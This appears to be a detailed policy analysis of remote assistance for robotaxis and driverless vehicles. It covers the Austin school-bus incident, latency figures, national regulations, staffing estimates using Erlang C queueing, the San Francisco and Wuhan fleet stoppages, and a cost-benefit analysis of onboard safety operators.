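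The usual worries about remote staff do little to explain this mistake. The agent worked in the United States, not in an overseas call centre. Network delay is an unlikely cause because the bus still had its stop arms out after the answer arrived. The NTSB has not published what the agent could see, how long they took to answer or why they answered as they did.

The wording of the question may have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could have been an answer to either. It also asked about the scene but did not mention that one answer would send the taxi past the bus. An agent who thinks they are labelling a picture may take less care than one who knows they are deciding whether to drive past children. The cars passing the bus may also have made it look as if it was not loading. These are guesses about this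 agent, but an assessor could test all of them on other agents.

In September 2026 the NTSB still listed the incident as under investigation, with no finding on its probable cause. It is also looking at similar incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. In November NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's school-bus recall had worked, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported. Waymo said it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour near school buses and had received no citations since March.

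### How sure an answer needs to be

A taxi that waits for a school bus whose signals are off loses a minute or so. A taxi that passes one whose signals are on may hit a child. Let p be the chance that the signals are active, W the cost of waiting for nothing, and H the expected harm of passing an active bus. Leaving the law aside, driving on makes sense only if

p × H < (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p < W / (W + H)

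If passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting behind an inactive one, the taxi should move only when the probability that the bus is active is below about 0.1%.

Now suppose the ADS puts the chance that the signals are active at 50% and asks an assistant who gets such questions right 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance is still 1%, which is ten times too high. A second assistant who independently gave the same answer would bring it down to about 0.01%. But two people looking at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake, so the second answer would lower the chance by less than this.

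These numbers are invented, and a different ratio of harm to delay would change the threshold. Still, 99% accuracy would be adequate for deciding whether a van has parked, but not for decisions about a school bus. A company that trains its assistants to one overall accuracy target may miss the difference. The taxi in Austin could also have taken the much simpler option of waiting until the bus drove away.

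### Whether the vehicle can reject bad advice

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, sent 14 questions about remote staff to each of seven companies that operate automated vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, sets out their replies. All seven said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its taxi would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality or created a safety risk, and Waymo wrote that its ADS can reject an assistant's suggestions. Markey's office replied that the Austin taxi had followed unsafe guidance.

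The companies' claim is believable for some kinds of advice. If an assistant draws a path through a parked car that the sensors clearly detect, the software can reject the path. A reader who commented on Koopman's article similarly argued that a vehicle should keep basic collision avoidance running and brake for an obstacle regardless of the control centre's instructions.

But an ADS usually asks for help because it is uncertain how to interpret the scene, so it can't reliably check the answer it gets. In Austin, the uncertainty was about what the lights and signs meant. The lane past the bus was presumably clear, so a check for obstacles would not have stopped the taxi. Obstacle checks can also fail. Koopman mentions a Cruise car that hit a city bus even though its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, had detected the bus. The car's camera-based software had apparently overridden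 the lidar.

A company could quantify its claim by feeding deliberately wrong answers to the ADS in simulation and counting how many it rejected. It should count separately for each type of question, because thousands of easy rejections about parked cars could hide a poor result for traffic signals.

### What the companies would not disclose

None of the seven companies told Markey how often their staff help the vehicles. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. That is a fair challenge to their advertising, but the number of requests is hard to interpret as a measure of safety, because a taxi programmed to request help when uncertain may make more requests than a less cautious one that keeps driving.

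The number of requests matters more for working out how many wrong answers assistants send to vehicles. If a fleet's assistants answered 100,000 questions a week and got 99.9% right, they would still send out 100 wrong answers. To judge whether that was tolerable, a regulator would need to know how many requests of each type there were, what share were answered wrongly and what the vehicles then did. The public lacks even the first of these because the companies refused to disclose it.

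Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. Half of its remote-assistance staff work abroad, and it had told a Senate hearing in February that it has staff in the Philippines. Waymo requires its overseas staff to hold a local driving licence but does not require an American one. Motional was the only other company with assistants who lacked an American licence. They were a few people who could not get one because of a physical disability.

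Markey's office calls Waymo's use of overseas staff risky because road rules differ between countries. The concern is reasonable for questions that depend on American rules, such as when to stop for a school bus, but it hardly applies to whether an object is a plastic bag. Markey's office also asked whether the assistant in the Austin incident held an American licence, but published no evidence that overseas staff make more mistakes. Waymo could settle this by publishing error rates for its overseas and US-based staff.

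### How far a vehicle travels during the delay

Delay, or latency, is the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the control centre. Most of the companies' figures are one-way averages. At 10 mph a vehicle covers about 4.5 metres per second, so it travels about 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay.

| Company | One-way delay reported to Markey | Distance at 10 mph during the longest delay given |
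|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | 2.2 m |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | 0.7 m |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | 1.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 0.9 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | 1.3 m |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | 1.5 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figures | Unknown |

These delays matter most to a remote driver, who sees a delayed picture and whose commands arrive late. Motional's figures, used here as an example although they describe a link for remote assistance, give a combined delay of 380 milliseconds. If the driver takes a second to react and the vehicle then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after about 7.4 metres from 10 mph and about 37 metres from 35 mph. The link delay accounts for 1.7 metres of the first distance and 5.9 metres of the second.

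Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 mph. According to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, Tesla allows this only after its staff have tried the other interventions. The speed limit is a sensible precaution because a vehicle at 10 mph can stop within a couple of metres if the connection fails. But Tesla gave no figures for the connection's delay, although its staff needed a fast link more clearly than any other company's.

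When an assistant helps a stationary vehicle, the network delay is usually trivial compared with the time the assistant needs to respond. If the assistant takes ten seconds to look and answer, another car at 35 mph travels about 156 metres. The extra tenth of a second that Waymo reported for its overseas staff adds 1.6 metres. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has identified a dangerous threshold for remote assistance.

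The total age of an answer can still matter a great deal, because a traffic light or a gap between cars may have changed by the time the answer arrives. In January 2024, a Waymo taxi ran a red light on an incorrect remote command. Koopman writes that a moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the taxi. According to the reports he cites, the cause was the incorrect command, not its age. But a correct answer that a light is green becomes just as dangerous once the light has changed, so the ADS should discard an answer when the scene no longer matches the images the assistant saw.

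### Rules on remote staff

Countries regulate remote staff under different names and draw the boundaries in different places.

| Where | Role | What the person may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, since 2021 | Technical supervisor | Release a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, suggest another, or deactivate the vehicle | Set qualifications; the vehicle must check each manoeuvre |
| Germany, since December 2025 | Remote driver | Drive the vehicle | A separate ordinance, limited to five years |
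| EU, Regulation 2022/1426 | Remote intervention operator | Do an on-board operator's tasks from outside | May not drive the vehicle |
| France, decree of June 2021 | Person carrying out a "remote intervention" | Switch the system on or off; order, change, stop or confirm a manoeuvre | Authorisation and training |
| California, from July 2028 | Remote driver | Drive the vehicle | Must be in the US, with a licence valid in California |

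The German rules, as Shi and colleagues set out, describe the division of work most fully. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a van, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition and inform the technical supervisor. The supervisor may then approve a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must check it and refuse if it might endanger someone. After a vehicle stops itself in this way, the supervisor must investigate and record the cause before the vehicle moves on. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

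German law thus turns the companies' assurance about bad advice into a legal duty. This is an improvement because an authority can test whether a vehicle complies. But the duty has the same weakness as the assurance, since a vehicle that cannot detect whether a bus is loading also cannot detect that passing it would endanger someone.

According to the reader who commented on Koopman's article, remote operators in France must complete special training and hold a licence for the type of vehicle they supervise. A blog comment is a weak source on the law, but the requirement would fit a system that treats the operators as part of a transport service.

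California's governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). An earlier version also covered remote assistants, according to the office of Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill. The digest of the final law includes no such rule for assistants, so Waymo could apparently keep its assistants in the Philippines.

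The distinction depends on what counts as driving. The June version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), separated remote drivers from assistants much as SAE International does, so the agent in the Austin incident would have been an assistant. If delay is the main worry, regulating remote drivers more strictly makes sense. But the legislature's findings, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), say that people "providing remote input" should also be in the United States because of delay, so the final rule is narrower than the reason given for it.

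California does require companies to reserve enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at once, and to have enough staff to respond immediately. Existing law also requires companies to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, so remote staff have to handle these calls as well as requests for help from vehicles. The person who answers must be able to immobilise a vehicle or get it moved.

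The UN rules approved in June 2026 cover these roles in much less detail. According to a working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination". The paper proposes that the UN group define the types of remote support in the next version, distinguish between monitoring, assistance and intervention, and state which of them the regulation covers. Without these definitions, two manufacturers could give the same job different names in their safety cases, and an approval authority would have no common definition to hold them to.

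### Koopman's objection to calling it advice

Koopman argues that by calling the work "assistance", companies can have people make dangerous decisions while treating them as if they had no role in safety. His examples include interpreting a traffic signal, deciding whether a shape is a person, and judging whether a vehicle can safely move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian. He says a company that calls this work advice has little reason to pay for qualified staff or reliable equipment, and competition will push it towards the cheapest labour the rules allow. He expects some companies to hand the questions to a chatbot.

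His prediction about costs is speculative, and he offers no data on staff quality. But the Austin incident supports his main point, since a single word from an agent overrode the vehicle's cautious behavior. Of his two proposed solutions, he prefers the one that holds the manufacturer responsible whenever its system accepts bad advice. If the system can't handle a situation, it should hand over completely to a qualified human driver. A complete handover would at least make it clear who is driving, but it could force a remote driver to take control over a poor connection when answering a simple question would have been safer.

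He also wants states to require a licence for the type of vehicle, documented training, regular skill checks and a record of who took part in each interaction. An industry consortium addressed some of these points in August 2026, when it issued SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026). It covers the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants, and human factors that affect their performance. It is voluntary, and one of its stated aims is to increase public trust. A company that follows it still has to show that its assistants give the right answers.

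### What an assessor should ask

Training records show only that staff attended a course, so an assessor should ask how well they perform afterwards. A company could mix test scenes with known answers into the normal flow of requests, as airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. The tests should include rare scenes, such as a bus that is loading while other cars drive past it, and should continue to the end of a shift. The company should report errors by type of question and count dangerous errors separately from those that only cause a delay.

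A driving licence is a reasonable minimum for anyone who interprets traffic rules, but it doesn't show that a person can read compressed video or knows the law in a city they have never visited. The assessor should ask whether assistants have passed a test on the rules of each place they serve. For remote drivers, the assessor should also ask for evidence that they have practised with the actual equipment, including its delay.

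Average delay is of limited use because the danger comes from the slow cases. The company should report the delay in each direction for the slowest 1% of connections, and how old the assistant's images are by the time the vehicle acts on an answer. It should also say how old an answer can be before the ADS discards it. A remotely driven vehicle needs a preset maximum delay for each speed, and must slow down or stop if the delay exceeds it.

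The assessor should read the questions as they appear on the assistants' screens. Each one should ask about a single fact and show which answer will make the vehicle move. Assistants also need a "cannot tell" option, which should keep the vehicle where it is or bring in a second person. The assessor should also check time targets, because an assistant who is reprimanded for slow answers has a reason to guess.

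The best evidence on lost connections comes from cutting the link on a test track at awkward moments, such as when the taxi is halfway round the delivery van on the wrong side of the road. Several companies told Markey that their vehicles stop in a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside, if they cannot reach an assistant in time. The assessor needs to know what happens if the link fails when the vehicle has no roadside to reach, or when a remote driver is in control because the ADS could not handle the scene.

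The test should also cover many vehicles losing help at once. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, reports that about 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, and that emergency crews trying to contact companies waited up to 53 minutes. California's new law excuses companies from responding immediately when a wider telecommunications failure outside their control has cut off their vehicles. That is fair to the companies, but when a stalled taxi blocks a fire engine, someone nearby still needs to be able to move the taxi.

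## How many remote staff a fleet needs

A stuck taxi can get remote help only if an assistant is free when its request arrives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. That ratio doesn't show whether 70 is enough, because Waymo's assistants take requests from a shared pool rather than watching particular vehicles. The number needed depends on how often vehicles request help and how long each request takes to answer.

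### Load and waiting time

The load is the average number of assistants who would be busy at once if every request got an answer:

load = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × handling time in hours

Handling time runs from when an assistant opens a request until they are free for the next one. Companies publish neither handling times nor request rates, so this example assumes both. If each of 3,000 vehicles on the road sends one request an hour and each request takes a minute to handle, the load is 3,000 × 1 × 1/60, or an average of 50 assistants busy at once. Seventy assistants can handle that load, and each would be busy 71% of the time.

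The other 20 are not wasted, because requests bunch up by chance. Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician who worked for the Copenhagen telephone company, worked out in 1917 how often callers would have to wait for a free line. With N assistants and a load of a, his formula, now called Erlang C, gives the chance that a request has to wait:

P(wait) = X / (S + X)

where X = (a^N / N!) × N / (N − a), and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(N−1)/(N−1)!

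The average wait over all requests is P(wait) × h / (N − a), where h is the handling time. The table applies this to 70 assistants and one-minute requests.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Load | Share of requests that wait | Average wait, all requests | Average wait, those that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.01 s | 3 s |
| 1.20 | 60 | 15% | 0.9 s | 6 s |
| 1.30 | 65 | 44% | 5 s | 12 s |
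| 1.36 | 68 | 74% | 22 s | 30 s |
| 1.38 | 69 | 86% | 52 s | 60 s |

A 38% rise in requests increases the average wait from almost nothing to nearly a minute because it shrinks N − a in the formula, the spare capacity to clear a queue once one has formed. A load of 50 leaves twenty spare assistants, who clear a queue in seconds, but a load of 69 leaves only one. At a load of 70 or more, the queue never clears, so the formula no longer applies.

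Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, that any free assistant can take any request, and that no request is withdrawn. Real fleets don't fully meet any of these assumptions. Waymo says in its letter to Senator Markey that assistants may handle only the types of request they are certified for. This makes waiting more likely, since two separate teams of 35, each with half the load, would keep about 4% of requests waiting, compared with 0.5% for a single team of 70. Waymo also says that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant answers, which shortens the queue. The independence assumption matters most because it fails when a fleet needs the most help.

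### What Waymo and Cruise have disclosed

Waymo, like the other companies Markey asked, would not say how often its vehicles request help, but its other figures give an upper limit on the assistants' time they use. With 70 people on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 staff hours a week. Its vehicles drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so on average they used at most about 10.6 seconds of an assistant's time per mile, or 1.8 minutes per ride. The true figures must be lower, since the 70 include staff who deal with collisions and the police, and nobody is busy all the time.

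Cruise, which General Motors owned, released more information in November 2023, a month after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) reports that its cars were in a remote session 2–4% of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Cruise's assistants were therefore busy for between 30% of their time (15 cars at 2% each) and 80% (20 cars at 4% each).

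If each request took a minute, Cruise's cars would have needed 12 to 15 seconds of help per mile, which is more than Waymo's staff could have supplied in 2026. Waymo's vehicles must have requested help less often or needed less time per request. But Cruise's cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, so its figures are not a guide to current systems.

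### How many vehicles one person can handle

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can manage "fan-out". *Fan-out: Measuring Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) estimates it by dividing the time a robot stays useful after an instruction by the time the person needs to give one. If each taxi needs one minute of help an hour, the fan-out is about 60.

Estimates like this of how many vehicles one person can handle are usually too high, because they leave out the time vehicles spend waiting for that person. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), added the time that drones wait while their operator is busy elsewhere, is getting their bearings, or has not noticed that a drone needs attention. Their estimates of how many drones one person could control fell by up to 67%. The same cut would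 reduce 60 taxis per person to about 20. The comparison is loose, because a taxi alerts the control centre when it needs help and the software finds a free assistant. But the assistant has to make sense of an unfamiliar street with each request, dozens of times an hour.

People also perform worse when they have too much work. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had volunteers supervise simulated missiles while answering messages. Performance dropped once the volunteers were busy more than about 70% of the time. Redirecting missiles is not much like reading a street scene, so the threshold may differ for remote assistants. If it holds, the 71% in the example above would already be at the limit, and staff would start making more mistakes well before a queue formed.

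Having far more staff leaves each operator with little to do. China long required one remote operator for every three driverless vehicles and has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress, a think-tank website. Under the old rule, 3,000 taxis would need 1,000 operators. If requests kept an average of 50 operators busy, each of the 1,000 would spend 5% of their time answering them. If they had to watch for trouble during the other 95%, they would have the same difficulty staying alert as a driver whose car almost never makes a mistake.

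### When many vehicles ask at once

Suppose the request rate across the fleet doubles to 6,000 an hour. The 70 assistants can answer 4,200 an hour, so the backlog at first grows by 30 requests a minute.

If each vehicle stops until it gets an answer, the backlog's growth slows, because stopped vehicles send no new requests. The backlog levels off when the 2,100 vehicles still moving send a total of 4,200 requests an hour. At that point, 900 vehicles, 30% of the fleet, are stopped, and each new request waits about 12 minutes. The backlog would get most of the way to that level in about an hour. Staff would still be answering requests as fast as before, and the company's average response time for the month might not look unusual.

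If 3,000 vehicles request help independently, the number of requests will almost never double by chance. A common cause, such as a storm, a street festival or a software fault, can easily double it by putting hundreds of vehicles in the same difficulty.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power across nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant before crossing, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was small. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. When the city asked people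 to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, told vehicles to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., but Waymo at first would not say how many vehicles had stalled. When the state's utilities commission asked, its representative called the information a trade secret (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). In a later filing, Waymo disclosed that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Senator Cortese's office gave a figure of about 1,500 stalled vehicles, which is hard to accept unless it counts stops, since one vehicle can stop several times.

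The day's average load would not have caused trouble. Spread evenly over those 11 hours, 7,000 crossings come to about 640 an hour. Even if every one had needed a one-minute check, they would have added only about 11 to the load of 50 in the example above, and 70 assistants could have handled the total of 61. But the requests came together. To overwhelm the 70 assistants, the vehicles in the dark area had to send another 1,200 requests an hour, or one from each of the 829 about every 41 minutes. A taxi that meets a dark junction every few minutes could easily send requests that often. Because assistants answer requests from a shared pool, a power cut in San Francisco could also have delayed answers to taxis in Phoenix, though Waymo has not said whether it did.

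The worst effects were on the emergency services. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo vehicles by hand, that one vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and that others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had started the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports from a hearing in March 2026 that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent long periods on hold. The hotline had the same weakness as the request queue, because both depended on staff whose work all arrived at once.

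Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* says that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their control centre, but also that Waymo described its system as overwhelmed. Waymo itself attributes the failure to too many requests. Both may have happened, but more assistants could have helped only with the excess requests. Koopman called the failure foreseeable, according to Smart Cities Dive. That seems right, because power cuts are common and a company can work out in advance how many of its vehicles would encounter a traffic light that is out.

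Waymo's main remedy was to cut the number of requests. It can now alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so vehicles at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as its product director explained in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. It also promised to keep a line to the city open throughout large events. The fleet-wide alert should prevent a repeat of this backlog, but not backlogs with causes Waymo hasn't anticipated.

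### Fleet-wide stoppages in 2026

On 31 March 2026, at around 9 p.m., more than 100 taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction". The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reported that some passengers could open the doors but were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with vehicles passing on both sides. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would come within five minutes, but nobody came. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cited local media reports that some people sat inside for nearly two hours.

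A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the taxis stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's servers, and that several cars ran into the back of them. The authorities have not confirmed this. Baidu had still not published the cause when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that the service had partly restarted on the outskirts of Wuhan.

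If the commentary is right, more remote assistants would not have helped, because the taxis could not contact them. Baidu lacked people on the ground. A crew that needs 15 minutes to reach and move a taxi can deal with four an hour, so clearing 100 in an hour would take 25 crews already out in the city. According to the same commentary, a draft national standard would require a vehicle to cope by itself when its connection or remote assistance fails. That is the better solution, provided the standard requires more than stopping in a live lane.

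On 4 July, heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco left dozens of Waymo vehicles stuck, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026)). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a line of Waymo taxis at one junction waited behind a disabled one without driving around it, and traffic behind them backed up into the Presidio. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, and press accounts do not mention a backlog of requests.

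The line of taxis shows another gap in the queueing calculation, which treats each request as a separate job. After the December power cut, a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some taxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. An assistant who sees one taxi's cameras at a time may tell that taxi to wait for the vehicle ahead, which is also waiting for an assistant.

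### Four ways to deal with a surge

Hiring more staff makes sense for daily and seasonal peaks but quickly becomes impractical for rare events. If requests doubled, the example fleet would need about 125 assistants instead of 70 to keep the share of requests that wait near 1%. A fivefold surge would take more than 250, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. On-call staff could cover part of the gap, but a backlog that builds within an hour leaves little time to bring them in.

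Cutting requests is cheaper and works at any fleet size, but it removes a check that somebody once thought necessary. Before dropping the confirmation at dark signals, a company should show that its vehicles cross them safely without it, for instance by comparing the vehicles' plans with the assistants' instructions. Messaging the whole fleet also carries more risk than clearing a single junction, because a wrong message about a power cut could affect hundreds of vehicles at once.

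A company can also reduce its fleet, at least temporarily. Zoox told Markey that it makes fewer taxis available when its assistants are too busy, a sensible rule that other companies could copy. If requests might double, 70 assistants could support about 1,500 vehicles with the same margin they have for 3,000 on an ordinary day. After the July gridlock, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for proof that automated vehicles can handle large-scale incidents, and some residents wanted them off the streets during big events. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith objected, in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), that hospital staff and night cleaners still have to get to work and back. His objection will carry more weight as more people depend on the service, which is a reason to set the limit before a fleet grows.

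The remaining option is a vehicle that can wait for an answer without endangering or obstructing anyone. Aurora says its driverless lorries can do this by pulling off the motorway. This is harder for city taxis, because several hundred of them would be looking for a free kerb at once and there may not be one. They would have to start looking when the queue for remote staff began to grow, before they reached a junction they might not be able to cross.

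This ability should take priority over the other three because it limits the harm from lost connections and unforeseen surges in requests, as well as from staff shortages. A regulator could test it by simulating the whole fleet on a weekday evening, leaving every request unanswered for half an hour, and counting the vehicles that end up in a traffic lane, across a junction or in front of a fire station. If the count is too high, the company should run fewer vehicles until the count falls.

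## How to weigh convenience and cost against safety

A taxi company could have avoided most of the trouble in San Francisco and Wuhan by keeping a driver in every car, but it would have had to pay them all. Economists compare such gains and losses by putting a money value on each, a method called cost-benefit analysis. Transport departments use it routinely, although it can sound callous when the losses include deaths. They use it because safety rules sometimes slow travel, as the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* points out.

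### The terms of the comparison

For any reduction in oversight, the comparison is

net value = time freed + labour saved + mobility gained − added crash harm − added disruption

Added crash harm is the expected cost of crashes with less oversight minus the expected cost with more. It is negative if reducing oversight makes driving safer, as when an automated driving system (ADS) replaces a human who drives worse.

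| Term | How to measure it | Value used in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Time freed | Hours in which a person no longer has to drive or supervise | $21.80 per person for each hour of travel saved |
| Labour saved | Paid hours no longer needed, less the cost of remote staff | Wages and benefits, about $45 an hour for a lorry driver |
| Mobility gained | What people would pay, beyond the fare, for trips they could not make before | No standard figure |
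| Added crash harm | Change in expected deaths, injuries and damage | $14.2 million per death |
| Added disruption | Delay to other people | About $33 an hour for a car with the average 1.52 people in it |

The values for time and car occupancy come from the US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026). The lorry driver's pay is $28.74 in wages plus $16.40 in benefits, both from a table by Caltrans, California's transport department. These figures are in 2024 dollars. The value for a death is in 2025 dollars and comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year.

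The US Department of Transportation (2013) defined the value of a "statistical life" by what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, rather than to save a particular person.

The official value of time, $21.80 an hour, applies to time that someone no longer spends travelling. The figure needs to be lower for someone answering email in a Level 3 car, because they are still travelling. Mobility is harder to value. Being able to travel alone may be worth far more than the fare to a blind person, but what they would pay for it also depends on how much money they have.

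### What a safety operator would have to prevent

Suppose a safety operator costs $30 an hour and the vehicle averages 15 mph in city traffic. The operator then costs $2 a mile, or $2 million per million miles. On cost alone, keeping the operator is worthwhile if, over a million miles,

share of harm the operator prevents × crash harm without the operator > $2 million

Human drivers on city streets cause very roughly $1 million of crash harm per million miles. This estimate is based on the American death rate and the human injury-crash rates that Waymo uses for comparison, with an assumed cost of $1.5 million for a crash with a serious injury and $150,000 for one with a lesser injury. It is probably too high, because a crash between two cars appears twice in those rates.

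The table shows how much harm an operator would prevent per million miles.

| Crash harm the ADS would cause alone | Operator prevents 25% | Operator prevents 50% | Operator prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million, a fifth of the human level | $0.05 million | $0.1 million | $0.18 million |
| $1 million, the human level | $0.25 million | $0.5 million | $0.9 million |
| $4 million | $1 million | $2 million | $3.6 million |
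| $10 million | $2.5 million | $5 million | $9 million |

In the third row, whether an operator is worth paying for depends on how much of the harm they prevent. An operator who prevents a quarter of it costs twice as much as they save, one who prevents half breaks even, and one who prevents 90% saves almost twice what they cost. In the top two rows, even a perfect operator would cost more than the harm they could prevent.

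Waymo's simulations of its early test fleet imply that operators prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or 62%. If operators prevent the same share of harm, an operator is worth $2 million only if the ADS alone would cause at least $3.2 million of harm, about three times as much as human drivers would. But most of those contacts were minor, and operators may prevent a different share of serious crashes.

Operators also tend to catch a smaller share of mistakes as the ADS improves, so their value probably falls faster than the crash rate. If an ADS caused about a fifth as much harm as human drivers, as Waymo's injury record suggests, an operator would be a very expensive way to prevent the remaining harm.

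The wage of a person on board is easier to justify in a lorry than in a taxi. At $45 an hour and 60 mph, that person costs 75 cents a mile, so they need to prevent less than two-fifths as much harm per mile as the taxi operator. Lorry crashes also tend to be more severe. However, American rules limit most lorry drivers to 11 hours of driving in a shift. If the same limit applied to the person on board, the lorry would stand idle for much of the day, adding a cost beyond the wage.

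### What the sum leaves out

The comparison adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. Suppose a Level 3 system frees drivers who average 30 mph to do email, and an hour of email in the car is worth a third as much as an hour of travel time saved, or about $7.27. Over 100 million miles, the drivers gain about $24.2 million. At the 2024 value of $13.7 million per death, and counting only deaths, that gain would offset about 1.8 extra deaths. The American rate is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so the comparison would favour the system even if it more than doubled the death rate.

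Few people would accept that, in large part because the user gets the free time while pedestrians share the risk and get nothing. Cost-benefit analysis is usually defended on the grounds that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. But nobody can compensate a pedestrian who has died, and people who can't afford the new cars may never get a turn to benefit.

The inputs are also uncertain, and harm could exceed the likely figure by far more than it could fall below it. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a new release causes $0.2 million of harm per million miles and a 5% chance that a hidden fault raises this to $10 million. The expected harm is then $0.69 million, more than three times the likely figure. But an operator who prevented half of it would save only about $0.35 million and cost $2 million. Starting with a small fleet would be cheaper, and would limit the damage while the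 company finds out whether the fault exists.

Some people would also give extra weight to new kinds of crash, such as a car dragging a pedestrian it has already hit. One good reason is that a software fault can repeat across a whole fleet before anyone corrects it. Another is that a single shocking crash may turn the public against a technology that would have saved lives.

A third reason is what psychologists call betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of harm from something meant to protect. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working, while the other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People chose the first, though it was twice as likely not to work. A regulator who followed that preference on the roads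 would accept more deaths in total to avoid a few caused by machines. The risk of repeated faults and of a backlash is a much better reason for caution, because both can increase the number of deaths.

### The argument for early deployment

Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect automated vehicles could lead to many deaths. They modelled 500 possible futures, varying how fast automated cars improved, how fast people bought them and how safe ordinary cars became. Waiting did not save lives in the long run in any of these futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them in detail.

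| | Early deployment | Late deployment |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| When the cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| When they cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

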